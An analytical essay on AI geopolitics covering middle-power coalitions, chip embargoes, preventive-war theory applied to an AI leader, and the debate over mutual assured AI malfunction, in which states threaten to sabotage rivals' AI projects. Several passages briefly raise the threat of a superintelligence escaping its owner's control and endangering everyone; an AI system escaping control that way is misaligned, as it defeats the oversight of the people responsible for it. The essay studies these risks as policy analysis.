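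The public gap can even disappear while the true gap stays the same. Suppose the American company releases nothing after 1 June but continues its research at the same pace. On 1 December the Chinese model matches the best publicly available American model, and newspapers report that China has caught up, but the American company is still nine months ahead. Its rival can no longer learn from its newest systems, and foreign governments that rely on public tests would have less reason to respond. If those systems were also speeding up the company's research, its lead would be growing.

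## Alliances for and against an AI leader

Countries that cannot build frontier models still have things an AI leader needs. US treaty allies and Taiwan produce many of the machines and materials used to make advanced chips. China has the only frontier AI industry outside the United States and is recruiting diplomatic partners. Russia has nuclear forces but no frontier developer. The Gulf states, India, Brazil and others have energy, capital or large markets. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls a jurisdiction an "AI middle power" if it hosts no frontier developer but has enough market, regional or regulatory weight to influence how others' models are used. That definition covers many US allies as well as states aligned with neither the United States nor China.

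### What third countries can withhold

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that SMIC cannot buy. Taiwan's TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, South Korea is a leading producer of high-bandwidth memory, and Japan supplies materials and production equipment. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), a study of how states would behave if AI progress were rapid, concludes that such suppliers could only delay a superpower, which would probably build its own supply chain within a few years.

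The delay could still set the leader back considerably. If its compute was growing as fast as worldwide sales, about 2.5-fold a year, a complete embargo would leave it with 40 percent of the compute it would otherwise have had after one year, and 16 percent after two. But the leader would keep the chips it already owned, and those might be all it needed once AI systems could do AI research. An embargo would therefore work best before then.

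Intel and Samsung could make some of the chips that TSMC refused to make, and Micron, an American company, produces high-bandwidth memory. Nobody can replace ASML, but a Dutch embargo on its machines would take the longest to have an effect. Chipmakers would keep the machines they had already installed, so the embargo would mainly limit new factories.

So far these suppliers have helped the United States hold China back. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that American export rules reach some foreign equipment made with American technology, and that Europe, Japan and South Korea rely on American processors, models and cloud services. The paper advises them not to use their supply positions as a weapon, since that would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. Taiwan has another reason for restraint, because it counts on American help against China.

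The European Union's best lever is its market, which has already changed how large American technology companies behave. But a regulator can set conditions only for models that companies want to sell in Europe, not for a secret government project or a model that a company keeps for its own research. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, judge that Europe's main levers give it limited influence, and find that Europe hosts only 5 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

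Talent gives other countries even less leverage. Segal reports that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented ones. A country that kept its researchers at home would slow American companies only gradually, and automated research would make the loss matter less.

Russia and other nuclear-armed states could threaten an AI leader with nuclear attack. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes this as an unreliable deterrent for middle powers, because it would be unclear which advance in AI would trigger an attack and the state making the threat would have no smaller step to take first.

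### The case for bandwagoning

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI", meaning strategies that let a country develop and use AI in its own interests. Yet it accepts that some countries will do better by committing to one superpower. Its main example is the United Arab Emirates, which gave up hopes of full technological independence and used its money and energy to bargain for privileged access to American AI. According to Egan, the deal announced in May 2025 includes a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. By comparison, Noetra, a Japanese venture building models for robots and industry, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

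American allies also depend on the United States for military protection. An ally that joined a coalition against Washington could lose both that protection and its access to models and chips.

The United States is organising its supporters through Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply of minerals, chips, computing power and models. Its 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the EU, which joined in June 2026 after France dropped its opposition. In August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling governments they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", but could not establish whether the department would send it. Brookings points out that the wording is broad enough to cover a project that Europe and Japan might start without China.

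*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls alignment with a superpower the "Vassal's Wager". The ally wins only if its patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a major war. The patron must then respect the independence of an ally that could not resist it. But a neutral country would also suffer from a great-power war or an AI system that escaped control, and it might have less claim on the winner's goodwill. Siding with a superpower can therefore be sensible even for a government that thinks the wager will probably fail.

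### Hedging with sovereign AI

A country that hedges buys AI from several suppliers and builds its own where independence matters most. Chatham House gives the example of Japan, which uses Nvidia chips and American cloud services but invests in Japanese-language models for government. Open-weight models make hedging cheaper, but it still takes a lot of technical skill and may make the United States, China and Europe all suspicious.

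Foreign customers lost access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026, which strengthened the case for hedging. Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea share large training runs, computing power and data while each keeps control of its own applications. Governments would guarantee demand by buying from the project. It would focus on power grids, hospitals, railways and similar systems, where buyers may care more about who controls the software than about its price.

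Brookings estimates that a credible effort would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national programmes can supply only tens of billions. It also expects American pressure, which could include conditions on chip licences and threats to security relationships. South Korea has done well with limited resources. Its science ministry counted eight notable South Korean models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, though none of the eight matched the best American and Chinese systems.

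Europe has been slower, though not mainly out of ignorance. In 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it hoped to mobilise €20 billion for "gigafactories", its name for very large AI data centres. It did not open bidding until seventeen months later, when it offered up to €10 billion of public money and hoped for at least €20 billion from private investors. Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone. Negele and colleagues conclude that Europe is underprepared for AGI and recommend that von der Leyen commission a report on how to prepare.

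Sovereign AI would give these countries a fallback if the leader cut them off. It would do little to limit the leader, which could keep its lead even as its customers became somewhat less dependent on it.

### Plans for a middle-power coalition

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes the most ambitious plan, a treaty that needs no superpower's support at the start. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and refuse to import AI services from them. If a country continued dangerous AI research, all members would impose the same penalties at the same time, escalating from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could claim a right of self-defence.

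The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's output and 20 percent of its population. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada together would pass the output threshold, but they have only about 9 percent of the world's people. The coalition would also need India or several other large developing countries. Egan wants Washington to build closer ties with India through a special AI partnership.

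In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht credits the plan's sponsors, the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, with being honest about what it would take, including threats to sabotage an ally's digital infrastructure. He sees no way that the US government would let other countries dictate its AI policy, because defying them would be popular at home. This seems right about an open ultimatum from allies, but less clearly so about a gradual loss of suppliers and customers, which American companies might lobby to end. Even then, Washington could offer individual members generous terms to leave, and the first to accept would probably get the best ones.

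The plan assumes that whoever automates AI research first gains a lead that can only grow. If copying, theft or hardware shortages let followers catch up, most countries would have much less reason to accept the costs of an embargo.

Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting...* recommends bargaining with the United States instead, on the premise that Washington needs its allies to beat China. Under its plan, the allies would supply chips and diplomatic support in exchange for access to frontier AI, and be willing to turn to China if Washington refused. Later they might demand "kill switches" that would let them disable American data centres if the United States broke the deal. If they still fell far behind, they would insist that any American superintelligence be unable to attack them.

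This would be bandwagoning backed by a threat to balance, and the threat has to be believable. Taiwan can hardly threaten to side with a government that claims its territory, and Japan would find it nearly as difficult. The bargain also depends on close competition between the United States and China. As the American lead grows, Washington needs its allies less, so Forethought wants them to press their demands early.

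Other proposals give the two superpowers the main role. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, and other states would join later. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that such a deal becomes harder to reach if AI development spreads to more countries or if fewer states align with Washington or Beijing. A successful middle-power bloc could therefore make it harder for the superpowers to agree on restraint.

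### What governments did in 2026

China created a new international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July, 29 countries including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan signed an agreement to found it in Shanghai. Xi presented it as an answer to the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Brazil, another country that Egan hoped to draw towards the United States, took part in the signing, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). By November WAICO had 38 founding members, but China was the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

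WAICO is at most soft balancing. It gives China diplomatic influence, and the State Department's draft letter suggests that Washington sees it as a rival. But its publicised aims are cooperation, safety and help for poorer countries. They do not include pooling chips, denying the United States anything or defending other members. Kazakhstan signed both the WAICO agreement and Pax Silica, which would be strange if either were a true alliance.

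France hosted the other main initiative, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. The first six countries to sign were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, and ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The Dutch government's list the next day added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Bessent took part in the discussions.

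The developers that signed the declaration promised to keep ways to shut down their models, even during training and internal use, and to support independent testing "where appropriate". Governments and companies also promised to share warnings about serious incidents. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak, and the text sets no common limits on risk. The declaration is ordinary diplomacy, since it concerns the dangers of AI in general and leading American companies signed it. It might still help other states notice a dangerous advance sooner, if the company responsible has signed it and discloses the advance.

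None of this is external balancing against the American lead. Pax Silica comes closest to an alliance, and it is on the American side. European and Japanese investment in AI is partly internal balancing, but much of it is industrial policy that these governments would probably have pursued anyway.

### Agreeing, paying and acting in time

A coalition against an AI leader would first have to agree that the leader is a threat. Many of the countries with the most leverage rely on the United States for protection against Russia, China or North Korea. If Walt is right that states balance against the most threatening power, these countries will oppose the United States as AI leader only when they fear it more than they fear those neighbours. Past coalitions often failed even when their members bordered the threatening state.

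The alliance's members would also have to divide the costs. An embargo would hurt a few Dutch, Taiwanese, South Korean and Japanese companies most, while every country that feared American dominance would benefit. The other members would need to share the effects of American retaliation and compensate the suppliers, much as Britain paid its continental allies to fight Napoleon. A supplier that doubted it would get this help would be better off if it kept selling.

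The coalition would then have to act before the lead became decisive. To save time, the treaty plan fixes the red lines and penalties in advance. Its designers concede that even complete economic isolation may fail once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach, because temporary losses would seem minor compared with total victory. The best time for an embargo is therefore while the leader still needs many more chips. In late 2026, that would mean asking governments to give up American technology and risk losing American protection over a danger that many of them still doubt.

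## Why a state falling behind might attack

A state that can neither catch up with an AI leader nor form a coalition against it can still attack the leader's projects. That could start a war between nuclear powers, which neither government would want. Political scientists have explained why states sometimes fight even when they agree about which is stronger and would both gain from a settlement.

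### The commitment problem

War is costly, so there is nearly always a settlement that both sides would prefer to it. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, the stronger has a 60 percent chance of winning a war over it, and fighting would cost each of them 10. The stronger state expects to get 50 from a war and the weaker one 30, so both would do better with any division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) gives essentially two reasons why rational governments might still fail to reach such a bargain. They may have secrets about their strength or resolve and a reason to lie about them, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the bargain.

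Trust between states is hardest when one is growing stronger. The rising state can promise generous terms now, but it will be able to demand better ones later, and no court can hold it to its promise. If the declining state expects to lose enough, it does better to fight while it still has a reasonable chance of winning. This is called the commitment problem, because the rising state cannot commit to not using its future strength, even if that commitment would save it from a war.

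In this account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion. Neither state has to be aggressive or mistaken. Fearon's example is the war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but control of much of the Gulf's oil would have given it considerable bargaining power over a country that relied on oil. Likewise, China might attack an American AI project without fearing an American invasion, simply because it expected that the United States could soon dictate terms over Taiwan.

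The classic case is Germany in 1914, whose leaders accepted a serious risk of war partly because Russia was growing stronger and could later have pursued policies in the Balkans that threatened the stability of Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in exchange for not being attacked, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon also cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

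Many states have declined without attacking anyone. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the shift in power has to be both large and rapid. A state that expects to grow stronger can try to buy off its rival by giving it everything in dispute for now. If power shifts slowly, such payments can make up for what the rival will lose in the next period. If it shifts quickly, they cannot. When both governments care a lot about the future, the rival attacks if

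Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*,

where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning a war and *d* is the fraction of the disputed value that a war would destroy. If a war would destroy a fifth of the value, that chance has to jump by more than 25 percentage points. If a war would destroy half, no jump is large enough.

War is easier to justify in Fearon's model than in Powell's. Suppose a state has an even chance of winning today, values each year at 95 percent of the one before, and would lose two years' worth of everything in dispute by fighting. In Fearon's model, it should attack if its chance of winning is about to fall permanently by little more than three percentage points. The models differ in who sets the terms later. In Powell's, the declining state makes the offers and keeps whatever is saved by avoiding war. In Fearon's, the rising state demands as much as it can without provoking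 a war, so its rival either suffers the losses of fighting now or concedes almost as much later. Fearon's assumption seems closer to the truth for an AI leader with a decisive advantage.

Smaller shifts can also lead to attacks. According to Levy, this is most likely when a shift crosses an important military threshold, and the clearest example is acquiring nuclear weapons. A model that could find a rival's missile submarines would cross such a threshold, but one that writes somewhat better software than its competitors would not.

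The commitment problem is most extreme when one state would gain a decisive advantage. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that other countries could not, by definition, punish a state with such an advantage for breaking its treaties. The leader's rivals might much prefer a promised share of the wealth from superintelligence to a nuclear war, but they would have to rely on the leader's goodwill to receive it.

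### A worked example

The following model is only an illustration, and it is simpler than Fearon's or Powell's. A state that is falling behind has one unit of value now and could have *N* more later. If it attacks now, it wins everything with probability *p* and otherwise gets nothing, and either way it pays *c*, the cost of the war. If it waits, it keeps its one unit, but the leader later demands all the rest. The state can then fight, with a chance *q* of winning, or give in and get nothing more. Attacking now pays if

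*p*(1 + *N*) − *c* > 1 + max(*Nq* − *c*, 0).

The last term is whichever is better for the state falling behind, fighting later or giving in. The later war need not happen, because a leading state that also wants to avoid it can concede just enough that its rival would gain nothing by fighting.

Suppose *N* = 9, so most of the value lies in the future, and *p* = 0.4, so the state would probably lose even if it attacked today.

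| Case | *q* | *c* | Value of attacking | Value of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild decline | 0.35 | 1 | 3 | 3.15 | Peace |
| Total eclipse | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | Attack |
| Total eclipse, ruinous war | 0 | 5 | −1 | 1 | Peace |

Under mild decline, peace is fragile because the state would attack if *q* fell below one-third. Under total eclipse, it attacks despite having only a 40 percent chance of winning, because waiting leaves it with almost nothing. If war would be ruinous, the state does not attack, but only because it prefers domination to destruction. When *q* = 0, it attacks only if the cost of war is below 3.

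In the model, an enforceable promise to share later gains could prevent the attack. Suppose that, in the case of total eclipse, the leader offers its rival a quarter of the later value, or 2.25 units. Waiting is then worth 3.25 units to the rival, so it no longer wants to attack. The leader keeps 6.75 units, compared with the 6 it could expect from a war before subtracting its own losses. Both would therefore gain from the deal. But without enforcement, the leader can keep the 2.25 units when they come due, because by then the rival can no longer win a war.

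Fearon notes that one way to avert an attack is for the leading state to give its rival some of the sources of power as well as a promise. In the old European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. Model weights and chips are easier to hand over than provinces, but a government racing for dominance would be reluctant to part with them.

### When a government cannot see what its rival is building

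Fearon and Powell treat the shift in power as given, perhaps the result of economic growth. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue that most large and rapid shifts come from deliberate military investment, which a state can choose not to make. If its rivals can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it, and peace holds. If they cannot, the state may be tempted to arm secretly and present them with a fait accompli. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

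Companies have commercial reasons to build large data centres, so a rival cannot tell from outside whether a new one will serve chatbot customers or automate AI research. By the logic of Debs and Monteiro, the rival might then attack an ordinary commercial project. Spies inside the leading companies could make such a mistake less likely.

Doubt can also discourage an attack. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states know how power will shift, and has them estimate it from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause some wars in this model, but fewer than in the standard ones. This is consistent with Debs and Monteiro, because the doubts are different. A government that suspects a rival of secretly building a decisive weapon has reason to act before it is sure, but one that can see its rival's programme and does not know whether it will produce anything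 decisive has reason to wait. China may well have both doubts about American AI. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* says that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks.

More openness would not always help. Powell describes how Britain and France made concessions to Hitler in the 1930s while they were unsure what he wanted. As the British government learned more, it became convinced that nothing it was willing to give would satisfy him, and it went to war. A country that saw a rival's AI project clearly might likewise find that its fears were justified.

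A state planning an attack has secrets too. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they would win a war, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at about 50% if it struck immediately. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. It could not prove this improvement to Russia without giving away its plans, so Russia kept refusing to compromise. A government that had found a way into a rival's data centres would have the same difficulty, because the rival would immediately block that route on learning of it.

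### RAND's estimate of the risk

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from RAND, applied this theory to AGI. The newsletter Import AI quotes their framework, which has four variables:

- the characteristics of the expected shift in power
- how effective different preventive strategies would be
- how much those strategies would cost
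- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including conflict over excessive demands

These factors match the parts of the worked example fairly closely. The shift is the fall from *p* to *q*, effectiveness raises *p*, and the cost is *c*. A state's beliefs about whether conflict is inevitable determine how much it expects to keep if it gives in later, which the example sets at zero.

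Burdette and Demelash considered three scenarios in which the pressure to attack might lead to war and concluded that the probability is low in absolute terms. The danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect rapid change and a lasting first-mover advantage. In *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees an awkward choice for people who advise governments. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more likely to attack, but few people would want to keep them ignorant.

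They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. Although the state with the monopoly is ahead, it too expects to decline, because its advantage will shrink when a rival builds AGI. Suppose that it has a 90 percent chance of winning now, and that if it waits, the two states will divide the later value equally. Attacking is worth 9 − *c* and waiting is worth 5.5, so it attacks if the cost of war, *c*, is less than 3.5. This is only slightly above the tipping point of 3 for the follower facing total eclipse. The difference in cost probably matters more, because a state with AGI might be able to disable a rival's project at low cost and defend itself against retaliation, while a state without AGI would be attacking the stronger side.

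If Burdette and Demelash are right, preventive attack is at least as likely to entrench one state's dominance as to prevent it. American discussion of striking Chinese data centres fits this pattern, since the United States is ahead.

History also suggests that the means of attack matter as much as the motive. Lee's *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* examined twelve shifts in power among the great powers between 1860 and 1945. In most of them, the outcome depended on the declining state's military strategy. War was likely if that state planned to win quickly by manoeuvre, and the shift usually passed peacefully if it expected a slow war of attrition. Twelve cases are few, and a government that already wants a war may choose a strategy for winning quickly. But if Lee is right, a cyberattack or a missile strike on a few data centres could tempt a declining state more than a general war with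 the United States would.

### The argument that racing leads to war

Katzke and Futerman are much more worried in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They address Americans who want the United States to race China to superintelligence, and who assume that the winner will gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that China would see the American project as a threat to its survival, and might attack the data centres and chip factories behind it. A US project could avoid a serious risk of war only if China did not know what superintelligence could do, if the project stayed secret, or if China expected to win the race itself.

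They doubt that the United States could rely on any of these conditions. If China were unaware of superintelligence's importance, it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race. Secrecy would be hard to maintain because a project of this size needs a lot of electricity, specialised equipment and many researchers. The Soviet Union obtained important information even from the Manhattan Project. China would expect to win only if the race was very close, in which case the United States would have no lead to give it time to make its AI safe. In the model's terms, each condition prevents war by keeping China's own estimate of *q* high.

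If China can steal American research and model weights, it can keep up without attacking, but the United States then gains little from racing. Security good enough to prevent theft gives China more reason to attack, and it might also concentrate the American project in a few places, which would make it easier to destroy.

A full nuclear exchange would be as bad for China as the American project it was trying to stop. Katzke and Futerman therefore expect a more limited attack, using cyberweapons, conventional missiles or possibly tactical nuclear weapons, in the hope that neither side would want to escalate. They cite a war game about an AI race in which trailing states regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader. Players don't face the consequences of a real war, so the game is weak evidence about what governments would do.

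Katzke and Futerman think the two countries could avoid this because the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. In their example, each gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back unless it is at least 89 percent sure that the other will race. But they value winning at only 2 because they think the winner might lose control of its AI or its democracy. A government that valued winning at more than 10 would race whatever its rival did, as in the prisoner's dilemma that RAND modeled.

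### Beliefs and costs

Patell and Guest place Burdette and Demelash at the low end of published views about the risk of preventive war, and Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. Katzke and Futerman are harder to place, because they describe what would happen if governments believed in a decisive advantage without saying how likely that belief is. Burdette and Demelash agree that the danger is greatest when leaders believe this. The two papers therefore disagree mainly about which values of *q* and *c* are realistic.

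Katzke and Futerman in effect set *q* at zero and assume that China knows it. Suppose instead that China thinks there is some chance of total eclipse and that otherwise *q* will stay at 0.4. If a war costs 1, China should attack once it puts the chance of eclipse above 23 percent. At a cost of 2, the threshold rises to about 38 percent, and at 3 or more, China should not attack even if it is certain of eclipse. A government that gives even odds to each of the three beliefs Patell and Guest list is below both thresholds, while one that is 90 percent sure of each is well above them.

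Fearon himself doubts that AGI would let one state completely eclipse its rivals. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that nuclear powers would remain vulnerable to each other. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, also predicts that nuclear deterrence would be hard to overcome even with superintelligence. However, Karl Mueller points out in the same collection as Fearon that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a threat that is technically impossible could still provoke an attack.

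The low estimate seems more convincing for late 2026. Chinese leaders have shown little sign of expecting a decisive American advantage, and the harm from a war with the United States would probably far outweigh anything they could expect to gain. But the estimate dates from 2025 and could quickly become outdated if leaders change their minds.

All these calculations assume that a successful attack ends the threat permanently, but a strike on a data centre might only delay the leader. In the case of total eclipse with a cost of 1, war is worthwhile only if the attacker saves more than four of the nine later units. A state that fails at covert sabotage, unlike one that loses a war, may still keep what it has now. If sabotage has a 40 percent chance of working and a cost of only 0.1, including the risk of retaliation, it is worthwhile when success would save more than a quarter of one unit.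 A government that would never start a war over AI might therefore still sabotage a rival's project.

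## Mutual assured AI malfunction and whether its threats deter

In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Sabotage costs much less than war, and they think the prospect of it will keep states from trying to dominate the world with AI. They named the proposal after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Critics at three research organisations objected within about six weeks, and Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, replied that September.

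### The argument

The argument starts from the threat that a superintelligence, an AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would pose to countries that do not have one. An owner who controls it may be able to subdue them, and if the owner loses control, the AI may endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have reason to fear the project in either case, and a promise to use the AI peacefully addresses only the first danger. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that even the leader's allies would have good reason to worry about a loss of control.

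Large AI projects are also easy to damage. Frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres too big and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A company could fix these weaknesses, but its competitors would be spending the same time and money on better models.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that rivals with both the motive and the means "will act to disable threatening AI projects" before their owners can use them. A government that foresees this has little to gain from a bid for dominance, so it holds back.

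The possible attacks form an escalation ladder, from covert sabotage to overt cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting at the lower end gives the other government a chance to back down.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make this standoff safer by explaining the escalation ladder to each other and discussing which projects they would not tolerate. Developers would build data centres away from cities, so that an attack killed fewer people, and governments would learn to tell a dangerous project from one that runs chatbots. Inspections, eventually with help from AI, would replace some of the spying. States would also avoid hardening their projects in ways that looked like preparation for a breakout. In effect, each government would leave its AI projects open to attack in exchange for its rivals doing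 the same.

### A prediction and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will sabotage, or threaten to sabotage, bids for AI dominance whether or not anyone adopts their plan. They also recommend that governments accept this situation and make it more stable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complained that the paper blurs the prediction with the recommendation, and a defender of the proposal admitted in the comments below the article that the paper could have been clearer.

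An objection to one claim may not apply to the other. If data centres turned out to be easy to defend, the prediction would fail. If attacks on them were likely to start a nuclear war, the recommendation would look terrible, but the prediction could still hold because governments might attack anyway.

Hendrycks and Khoja think many complaints about MAIM are really about the race to superintelligence. They argue that governments would misread each other's projects and feel pressure to strike early even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and that clearer threats would make this less dangerous. This is a good answer where governments are already considering attacks, but less convincing where they are not, because MAIM asks them to prepare and announce attacks they might otherwise never have considered.

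Whether the recommendation is sound also depends on values. Oscar Delaney, in his later analysis for IAPS, compares a future in which MAIM leads to nuclear war, one in which it leads to a long joint slowdown, and one in which the United States races ahead alone. Let *e* be the chance of nuclear war under MAIM, and count that outcome as worth nothing. Let *a* be the chance of making superintelligence safe with the extra time and *b* the chance without it. If *S* is the value of a future that the United States and China share and *U* the value of one that the United States dominates, MAIM is the better choice when

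(1 − *e*) × *a* × *S* > *b* × *U*.

If *a* is 0.8, *b* is 0.5, *S* is 0.8 and *U* is 1, MAIM is better than racing as long as the chance that it leads to nuclear war is below 22 percent. Someone who valued the shared future (*S*) at only 0.6 would prefer racing even if MAIM carried no risk of war. The formula overstates the case for racing because it assumes that racing never leads to war.

Whether rivals can limit an AI leader is mostly a question about the prediction.

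### Seven conditions for deterrence

David Abecassis tested MAIM against earlier research on deterrence in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long warned that superintelligence could destroy humanity, so he had no quarrel with the aim of preventing it. He lists seven conditions for a threat to work:

1. The target cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line.
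2. Other states can tell when it crosses.
3. They can communicate clearly where the line is.
4. They are able to carry out their threat.
5. They are willing to carry it out.
6. The threatened cost is larger than the gain from going ahead.
7. The target takes costs and benefits into account.

Abecassis thinks MAIM's main failing is the lack of a clear red line that outsiders can monitor. He also doubts that sabotage could do enough damage to outweigh the attraction of world dominance.

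### Where the red line would be

Hendrycks's main proposed red line is an intelligence recursion, which he expects to take months and be visible to rivals. Abecassis replies that a threat tied to this point comes about as late as possible. The step from autonomous programming, which everyone accepts, to a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal might then be very short.

A leader could also approach the red line so gradually that no single step justified an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. This may already be happening, though perhaps not deliberately. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that coding agents now do so much AI engineering that the early stages of a recursion are arguably under way. If so, American companies are already part of the way to the red line, and it would be hard to say when China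 should have objected.

Drawing the line at an earlier level of ability is hard because models tend to improve at many things at once. A company that trains a model to write better software will probably also get one that is better at AI research. A rival that tried to forbid the dangerous abilities would therefore have to forbid many ordinary products too. Developers also cannot reliably predict how good the next model will be at a given task, and they can make a finished model considerably more capable with further training and better tools.

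Hendrycks and Khoja respond that deterrence does not need a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney's example is Russian aircraft, which operate more cautiously near NATO territory than they would if nobody ever shot at them. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that "AGI" alone would be too vague a threshold. They want governments to keep talking about what they would not tolerate, and say that a small early attack can make this clear if talking fails.

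These examples show that vague threats can work. But a government that attacks a power grid knows it is doing something hostile, and it can easily avoid coming close to such an attack. An AI company, by contrast, approaches a recursion by getting better at its normal work, and it would lose customers if it held back. Abecassis's own example of deterrence, the American commitment to Taiwan, differs from AI in the same way. Washington is vague about how it would respond to an invasion, but an invasion would be easy to recognise. Ambiguous threats are therefore more likely to deter a sudden leap towards a recursion than a slow approach.

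Abecassis would move the line much further back, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. Outsiders can see a factory or a data centre more easily than a research method. But the earlier line would also block many harmless uses of AI. By 2026 it would mean threatening an enormous existing industry, which would be much harder to justify than threatening a project that everyone recognised as a bid for dominance.

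### What outsiders can see

A rival has to know how close the leader is to superintelligence, and Jason Ross Arnold doubts that it could in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He points out that chips, compute and data centres are easiest to count but may be poor guides to progress. New algorithms and model designs can matter just as much, and satellite images reveal little about them. The release of DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials, even though the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years.

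Arnold adds that a breakthrough could arrive faster than an intelligence agency can report it, and that the work is spread across many laboratories, at least a dozen of them in the United States. A spy who learns how close a company is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it, so the leader has reason to treat monitoring as theft. A government that wants to avoid sabotage can spread false information to make its progress look slower.

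Suppose that one in twenty large AI projects is a real bid for dominance, and that analysts correctly flag 90 percent of these bids but also wrongly flag 10 percent of ordinary projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 45 real bids and 95 ordinary projects. If their government sabotaged every flagged project, about two-thirds of its targets would be ordinary projects, and it would still miss five real bids.

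Uncertainty also creates pressure to strike first. A government may expect to be attacked if its rival thinks it is close to superintelligence, and so decide to attack first. The rival can reason the same way, even if neither state is close.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous but say that it comes with the race to superintelligence and that MAIM would reduce it, because the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, since a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but gets them only if the threat already works. He says a state could threaten other assets until its rival agrees to inspections, but he calls this blackmail, which states tend to resist.

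The circle is less of a problem than Abecassis suggests, because states can spy without permission and can do so first. American openness also helps while the United States leads. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are much harder to infiltrate than American ones, so China, which has the greater need to spy, also has the easier job. But this advantage will shrink if American companies tighten their security, which they already have good reason to do to prevent ordinary theft.

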